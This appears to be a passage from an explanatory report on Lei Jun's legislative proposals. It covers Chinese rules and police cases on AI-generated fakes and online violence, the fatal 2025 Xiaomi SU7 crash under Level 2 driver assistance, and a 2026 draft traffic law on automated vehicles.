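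The opinion partly meets Lei's request on evidence, with provisions on how courts should establish technical facts and examine AI-generated evidence. Zhao adds that judges may require an AI developer that denies copyright infringement to produce records about its training data and how the model works. This could help a singer with a copyright claim against a company she suspects of training a model on her recordings, but it would not help someone identify the person behind a throwaway account.

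### A draft law on online violence

The closest thing to the law Lei wanted is the draft Anti-Online Violence Law, which addresses a different problem. The CAC published it on 29 July 2026 and invited comments until 28 August. Barbara Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, calls it China's first national law specifically on online violence. One of its 60 articles forbids people and organisations to use generative AI or personalised recommendations to commit online violence.

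The draft defines online violence as concentrated or sustained online activity that violates rights such as those to reputation, privacy, likeness or personal information. Examples include mass insults, malicious rumours and continuing harassment. The many fake Lei clips of October 2024 could meet this definition if a court considered them insulting enough. A single false advertisement probably would not, and a private phone call to a grandparent would be even less likely to.

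Within its scope, the draft goes well beyond Lei's encouragement of platforms. They would have to verify users' identities, apply the labelling rules, trace harmful AI content to its source and report it to the authorities. They would also have to give users a quick tool for saving evidence, and stop the spread of online violence immediately when they found it. The largest platforms would publish yearly reports on online violence. Users could appeal to a platform that restricted their accounts.

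The draft would also help victims pursue anonymous offenders. In China, some cases of insult and defamation reach a criminal court only if the victim brings a private prosecution, which is difficult without the offender's name. If a victim had real trouble producing evidence, the court would have to ask the police to help. Victims could apply to their local court for an injunction, but only if the platform had failed to take the necessary measures. According to Xinhua, people who organise or incite online violence would face heavier punishment within the limits of the law.

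The draft still has more stages to pass before it can become law. The State Council, China's cabinet, normally approves a bill of this kind before the NPC's Standing Committee considers it, usually at two or three sessions. A general AI law is further off. According to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, observers once expected one in 2024, but China entered 2026 with a patchwork of rules and technical standards. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write targeted rules for each technology or risk. A law on face-swapping would fit that approach, but regulators have so far chosen to cover the subject in separate rules on labels, virtual humans and online violence. The resulting system has more rules but is still close to the scattered one Lei complained about.

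Lei's influence on these measures is hard to establish. The state body that received his suggestion had to reply to him, but its reply would not normally appear in the NPC committee reports Changhao follows, because those deal with bills, not suggestions. The CAC's notice on the draft law and Xinhua's and CCTV's reports on the court's opinion do not mention him.

### Police action over fakes about Xiaomi

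China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified that year, driven by the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Xiaomi was the complainant or target in several police cases, which concerned damage to its business more than copies of Lei's voice.

Gizchina's *How China's "Black Traffic" Industry Targeted Xiaomi* (April 2026) reported that several suspects were under criminal investigation for a campaign against Xiaomi and other carmakers. They had allegedly used nearly 10,000 social media accounts since late 2024. Automated tools wrote and rewrote false stories, which the accounts posted in bulk. The operators earned money from the attention, so they did not need a rival company to pay them. At the time, the CAC was running a three-month campaign against AI-generated misinformation and fake accounts, and electric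 cars were among its priorities.

Police in the city of Xi'an announced a similar case on 17 June. *西安警方打掉AI造谣团伙* (Yu and Xu, 2026) reports that officers caught 14 people at three media agencies, which run or manage large numbers of social media accounts. The agencies had used AI to make false videos and posts about Xiaomi and matched them at random with accounts on different platforms. The police traced more than 340,000 yuan (about $50,000), seized 29 computers and 26 phones, and put four people in criminal detention, which is custody during an investigation and not a conviction. Xu Jieyun, an aide to Lei and a senior marketing executive at Xiaomi, thanked the police and warned others in the business that some money should not be made.

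On 3 August Xiaomi announced the results of two complaints against individual users of short-video platforms. According to the company's statement, carried by the news site The Paper, one user had long made fake crash videos with AI, harmed the reputation of Xiaomi's cars and insulted its executives. The police gave that user seven days of administrative detention, a penalty they can impose without a trial. The other user, who had made a fake crash video, was fined. The authorities also had the links to the offending content deleted.

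These cases weaken Lei's argument that the police needed a new law. China's Criminal Law already punishes people who seriously damage a company's commercial reputation with invented facts, and the police can impose lighter penalties for smaller offences. Investigators also found the people behind a large network of accounts. But Xiaomi has lawyers, staff who can collect evidence and a name that attracts attention, so an ordinary person whose voice was cloned might not get the same help.

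### Criticism, jokes and the limits of protection

A fake crash video is a fairly easy case because it presents an invented accident as real, and people may rely on it when choosing a car. But an insult may express an opinion that nobody can prove true or false. Xiaomi's statement lists both against the user who was detained, without saying what the punishment was for each. Xiaomi did not accuse the second user of insulting anyone, and that user was only fined. The first user's detention may reflect the number of videos, the insults or both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to insult a powerful company without inventing facts.

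Xiaomi's critics also have genuine grievances. Gizchina cites a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Qianjiang Evening News, which argued that concerns about Xiaomi's door handles and driver-assistance accidents deserve real answers. The newspaper warned that a company loses credibility if it treats all criticism as a paid smear. Lei has called Xiaomi's car business "one of the most slandered brands online", which makes it easy to confuse genuine complaints with smears. In its August statement, Xiaomi described its target more narrowly as people who use AI to fabricate and spread false videos. That limit is reasonable if the company and the police keep to it when a video is insulting but true, or obviously a joke.

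The consequences would be greater under the draft law on online violence, because it protects organisations as well as individuals. Its definition has no exception for satire or consumer complaints. If many angry car owners posted about the same defect in one week, their posts would be concentrated, and some would surely be abusive. Platforms would have to act quickly against online violence, and deleting a doubtful post would often be safer for them than defending it. The right of appeal offers some protection, but a post about a current controversy loses much of its value while its author waits for a decision.

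Parody is harder still under the Supreme People's Court's rules, because they depend on whether people can recognise the person, and a parody of Lei only works if they can. Suppose a village official advertises local millet in an AI copy of Lei's voice, as a pun on *xiaomi*, the Chinese word for the grain. Viewers would probably understand the joke, and buyers would have little basis for a fraud claim because they would get the millet they paid for. Lei would have trouble showing that the joke had damaged his reputation. But the official would still have used a recognisable copy of his voice commercially and without his consent. If the official imitated Lei without AI, the court's rule on synthetic voices would not apply, although Lei could still try to rely on the Civil Code.

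A synthetic voice infringes Lei's rights only if listeners can connect it with him, so one that merely sounds like a confident middle-aged businessman does not. The Beijing Internet Court applied the same principle to faces in Liao's case. The test can be a serious obstacle for less famous people, because a stranger may not recognise their voice even when a relative would, and a swindler who phones the relative needs to convince only that person.

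## Driver assistance: Lei's proposals and the fatal SU7 crash

On the day Lei asked for a law against face-swapping, he also asked the state to bring automated cars to market faster. Less than four weeks later, on 29 March 2025, three students died in a Xiaomi SU7 whose driver-assistance software had been steering until seconds before the crash.

### Assistance and automation

China's national standard for driving automation has six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software can steer and control the car's speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct mistakes at once. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving under set conditions, for example on certain motorways. A Level 3 driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals.

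A system's automation level largely decides who is responsible for a crash. Experts interviewed for Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) agreed that the human driver is responsible in a Level 2 crash, even if the software was steering. At Level 3, the system counts as the driver while it is active, but Chinese law did not then settle who was at fault if the system alerted the human to take over and the human responded too late. Yang Shengbing, an associate professor at Wuhan University of Technology, said many carmakers therefore classed systems close to Level 3 as Level 2, which kept the legal risk with their customers.

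All of Xiaomi's cars had Level 2 systems at the time. The students' car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a function that follows a planned route on the motorway.

### The proposal of March 2025

Lei's suggestion on automated driving was mainly about Levels 3 and 4. China was already running road trials of both, but Lei complained that carmakers could not plan products without knowing when they would be allowed to sell them. In the text published by Laoyaoba, he asked for a system in 2025 for provinces to recognise each other's test results. He wanted mass-produced cars to be able to drive themselves on motorways and city streets in 2026.

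He also asked for dedicated insurance by 2026, including compulsory cover, and for a national law giving automated driving systems a legal right to use the road, with further rules on accidents and liability. Like his suggestions on AI devices, these requests suited Xiaomi. Lei said one aim of the rules he wanted on software upgrades and data security was to lower development costs. Clear rules on liability and insurance would also help people injured by automated cars.

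One of Lei's requests was for the state to strictly regulate how carmakers use terms such as "smart driving", "automated driving" and "driverless", and to prevent exaggerated advertising. The industry ministry had already issued a notice in February, quoted in Shanghai Observer's *我曾信任系统* (2025), that forbade carmakers to name or advertise driver assistance in ways that implied it could work as automated driving. Tesla renamed its systems in China in March to comply.

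### The crash near Tongling

The three women were travelling from Wuhan to an exam for public-sector jobs in Anhui province. Roadworks near the city of Tongling had closed their side of the motorway, so traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway. On 1 April Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident”* gives the timeline in English.

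| Time on 29 March | What Xiaomi reported |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switched on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alarm for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree to the right; brake pedal at 38% |
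| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits a concrete barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Car starts an automatic emergency call |

The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h. The driver had between two and four seconds from the obstacle warning to the collision. She took over after about one second, faster than the 2.3-second average response time that TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) cites from the US road safety agency.

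Zhu Xichan, a professor of car safety at Tongji University, thought the warning had come too late, but also that the driver had not braked hard enough. His comments appear in *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), which puts the car about 64 metres from the obstacle at the time of the warning. A car at 116 km/h covers that distance in two seconds. Xiaomi had advertised that the SU7 could stop from 100 km/h in 35.5 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would need about 48 metres from 116 km/h. If the car travelled 32 metres in the second before the driver took over, it would have hit the barrier at roughly 65 km/h even under full braking.

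But if the warning sounded four seconds before the impact, the car was still more than 100 metres away, and full braking would have stopped it in time. Xiaomi's figures are therefore too imprecise to show whether harder braking could have saved the three women.

They also do not show that the driver was inattentive at the end. The distraction alarm came 16 minutes before the obstacle warning, and the reminder to hold the wheel came more than seven minutes before it. electrive's *Xiaomi crash in China raises questions about autopilot* (2025) nevertheless described Xiaomi's statement as putting some of the blame on her. Citing the alerts, Zhu instead argued that a car should stop a driver from using NOA if she stays distracted after two or more reminders.

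The larger gap in the timeline is before 22:44:24. Xiaomi did not publish what the cameras picked up, when the first cones or signs came into view, or why the software did not react earlier. A motorist who knew the road said that signs at the roadworks set a limit of 40 km/h. If so, the car was travelling at nearly three times the limit. An engineer told Shanghai Observer that a car's map data may not include temporary limits.

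The car was a Standard model, which relied on cameras and radar. More expensive versions also had lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance and works well in the dark. Huang Song, an investor in automated driving firms, said that a system able to detect obstacles 200 metres ahead should have stopped the car from a speed of 120 km/h. But the engineer cautioned that lidar's useful range depends on its precision and on how well it works with the software, so nobody can assume that it would have prevented the crash.

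Xiaomi chose which entries to make public. Zhang Xiang, the secretary general of an industry association for intelligent vehicles, compared a carmaker in this position to an athlete who is also the referee, and others in the industry wanted an independent body to hold crash data. Xiaomi gave its data to the police on 31 March, but the police had not published their findings by 7 April, and in mid-May reporters were still relying on the company's account.

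### What Xiaomi had told buyers

In its owner's manual, Xiaomi told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and not to rely on NOA in an emergency. But according to Southern Metropolis Daily, the company had advertised at a launch event that NOA could manage "construction avoidance" on motorways. It had also promoted its automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes if a collision is imminent, as adjusting its strategy to the level of risk.

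After the crash, Xiaomi said the Standard model's emergency braking responded only to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers. It worked at speeds of 8 to 135 km/h but did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. Xiaomi said comparable systems in the industry were similar. The limit has a technical reason, because a car that brakes for every small object may stop suddenly without need and cause a crash behind it. But few buyers would guess from the advertising that a car with "construction avoidance" had emergency braking that did not respond to the cones and barriers used at construction sites.

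Xiaomi had also received earlier warnings. In May 2024, the owner of a more expensive SU7 reported that NOA had failed on a motorway and the emergency braking had behaved abnormally. Xiaomi took the car back under a signed agreement but declined to share the results of its checks. In November that year, some Standard models hit walls or scraped other objects while parking themselves. Xiaomi blamed a fault in an online service that had disrupted the timing of the cars' software.

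### Lei's response and the families' questions

Lei first spoke publicly about the crash on the evening of 1 April, three days after it happened. In a post on the social network Weibo, he expressed condolences and said he could not answer many questions because Xiaomi had not had access to the car. He felt he should not wait any longer, and promised "whatever happens, Xiaomi will not evade".

Many people thought Lei had already waited too long. Huang (2025), in *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash*, reports that he faced a public backlash for posting photographs of cherry blossoms the day after the crash. Xiaomi sent a team to Tongling that same day, so the company knew the accident was serious, although this does not establish when Lei himself learned of the deaths. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's first statement gave no details of deaths or injuries. On 1 April,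 the driver's father said nobody from Xiaomi had visited the family. Xiaomi said its team would contact the relatives with police permission.

The father had asked Lei through the media why the emergency braking had not worked, why the battery had burst into flames and why the doors would not open. Xiaomi responded to the braking question by listing the objects that the function ignored. It denied that the car had ignited by itself and said that the violent impact had presumably caused severe damage throughout the car. Zhu thought that other electric cars would also have burned after hitting a post sideways at that speed.

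It remained unclear whether the car's doors could have opened after the impact, and Xiaomi said it could not tell. Huang reports that the two women in front could not get out, and that passers-by broke a window to reach the third occupant. Shen, in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that all four doors had mechanical emergency releases, which work without power. The releases were under storage panels inside the car, where a passenger might not find them during a fire and a rescuer could not reach them.

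The same problem returned in October 2025, when the driver of an SU7 Ultra died in Chengdu. Bystanders tried and failed to open the doors, according to Bloomberg's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Renews Scrutiny on Door Handle Design* (2025). The police suspected drunk driving, and a forensic report found that the car was travelling at 203 km/h three seconds before the impact. But the investigators also concluded that the driver died from the fire and not the collision, according to City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026), so he might have survived if the doors had opened.

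Lei said little in public for the rest of April. In May he wrote on Weibo that the past month had been the hardest since he founded Xiaomi and that he had cancelled meetings and trips. Feng notes in *Xiaomi founder has ‘the hardest time’ since fatal crash* that the post did not mention the crash. Lei was more direct in a speech to staff on 16 May. According to KrASIA's *After fatal SU7 crash, Xiaomi vows to rebuild trust*, he admitted that Xiaomi had seen itself as a newcomer while the public expected it to meet the responsibilities of an industry leader. He promised to build the safest car in its class. In KrASIA's account, he talked about testing, supply chains and management, but not about the families' questions or the advertising.

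### New standards and a recall

On 16 April 2025, the industry ministry introduced further rules on the names of driver-assistance systems, how carmakers present the systems' features and the limits of their use. The same day, it issued a stricter battery standard that requires the battery to prevent a fire. The old standard required a car only to warn its occupants five minutes before a fire became dangerous. In May, the ministry consulted on a safety standard for door handles and completed a draft that would make automatic emergency braking compulsory in all passenger cars. These measures closely match the father's three questions, though carmakers and regulators had been discussing some of the problems before the crash.

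The ministry's February notice had also covered software updates. Carmakers had once updated their driving systems every three to six months, but a professional tester told Shanghai Observer that by 2025 they were doing so every week or two. Frequent updates fix faults sooner, but they can also change how a car behaves before its owner has learned the limits of the previous version.

In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their motorway assistance might fail to recognise or respond properly to extreme situations. The OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025) describes the remedy as a software update sent over the internet. The recall confirmed a safety defect in the type of system the students had been using, but did not establish that the defect caused their deaths.

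Two months later Xiaomi announced that its emergency braking would get better at recognising stationary obstacles such as walls and poles, according to 42how's *Is Xiaomi's Enhanced Safety Driving System a Game Changer?* The upgrade addressed a limitation that Xiaomi had defended in April as normal for the industry.

Orders for the SU7 had already fallen by 55% in April 2025, to about 36,000, according to a Deutsche Bank estimate in Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025). The crash was only part of the reason; buyers were also unhappy about how Xiaomi had marketed one version of the car.

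### Training drivers or restraining carmakers

When the NPC met again in March 2026, Lei paid much more attention to Level 2. He proposed making it a traffic violation to take one's hands off the wheel and eyes off the road while using driver assistance. More than 60% of new passenger cars sold in China in the first three quarters of 2025 had Level 2 systems, according to figures he cited in Gasgoo. He also asked for clearer duties for carmakers in advertising these functions and training customers, and encouraged companies to offer advanced driving courses.

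Lei separately asked the authorities to work with carmakers to add smart-driving technology to the driving test and gradually give it more weight. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that he wanted drivers to think of driving as collaboration between human and machine.

Proposals like these can shift blame from the company to the customer. If a driver has passed a test on the limits of Level 2, a carmaker can more easily argue that she knew the risk. Under Lei's proposed offence, she could also be fined for relying on a system that its maker had advertised as nearly self-sufficient. A driver who does everything right can still crash. One woman told Shanghai Observer that she was holding the wheel at 110 km/h when her car, which the newspaper does not identify as a Xiaomi, mistook a stray line on the road for its lane and swerved into another car before she could stop it. The company's technicians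 told her she should have trusted the system to correct itself.

But misuse is also a danger. Another driver interviewed by the newspaper thought "smart driving" meant that the car was the driver and she was the instructor. When it turned the wrong way at a junction, she waited for it to correct itself, and it drove into a stone bollard. Her husband and the salesperson had both warned her to be careful. Carmakers also send buyers safety videos, but the tester said many owners skip them, and a compulsory test would reach those owners.

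Training might have helped near Tongling by teaching the driver to switch NOA off at the first sign of roadworks, rather than to react faster. The tester considered roadworks the worst place to use these systems. But the driver would have had to disregard Xiaomi's own claim about construction avoidance. Education works only if the advertising does not contradict it, which is a good reason to prioritize the duties Lei proposed for carmakers.

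To enforce his proposed offence, the police would also need more than a hands-off alert in a car's log to prove that a driver had let go, because the steering-wheel sensors that detect hands make mistakes. With one optional wheel on the new SU7, the original sensors could detect hands only at the three o'clock and nine o'clock positions. Xiaomi added a second method of detection, but Internet Info Agency warned in March 2026 that false alerts could still occur.

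### The draft traffic law

On 25 August 2026, the NPC's Standing Committee began its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a new chapter on automated vehicles. The draft would give Lei much of what he requested in March 2025. Automated vehicles could use public roads once they had been registered and tested for compliance with traffic rules. China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026) quotes the law professor Zheng Zhifeng as saying that the revision would be the first national law to recognise such vehicles as legal.

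If a car breaks a traffic rule while automated driving is active, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible. A company that believes its system was not involved would have to prove that. Beijing News (2026) adds that the police could obtain the vehicle's data after an accident. Together, these rules would reduce the advantage carmakers have from controlling the evidence.

The draft would also extend compulsory insurance to automated vehicles, but it leaves the details to the State Council. Lei had wanted a finished system by 2026. His other dates were also too optimistic, since Level 3 cars were still in commercial pilots in March 2026.

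The draft addresses liability more narrowly than Lei requested. It covers penalties for traffic violations but does not settle who compensates an injured person or when a carmaker is criminally liable. Zhang Li, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that it might be too early for the traffic law to divide civil liability among manufacturers, software developers and operators. Until legislators settle that question, judges can consult the Supreme People's Court's September opinion on AI disputes, which also deals with automated cars.

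Manufacturers would have to state truthfully the conditions in which automated driving works, and could not advertise it as working in others. This resembles Lei's request for strict wording, but the rule concerns automated driving functions, so the ministry's notice would remain the more direct limit on what companies can say about Level 2.

The draft has no clear equivalent to Lei's idea of punishing hands-off driving. Drivers who cause an accident while using a hand-held phone or watching a video could be fined 200 to 500 yuan (about $30 to $70) and lose their licence for three months. Zheng Fei, another professor at the university, told Yicai that the draft had no specific rule on how attentive a person must be when using driver assistance, and recommended adding one in later regulations.

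The draft treats cars that have only driver assistance as ordinary cars. The SU7 was a Level 2 car, so if the Tongling crash happened again under the draft, the manufacturer's duty to answer for violations would not apply. Responsibility would be uncertain even for a Level 3 car. Zheng Fei pointed out that the draft does not say who is responsible if a danger develops while the system is driving and the accident happens just after the human takes over.
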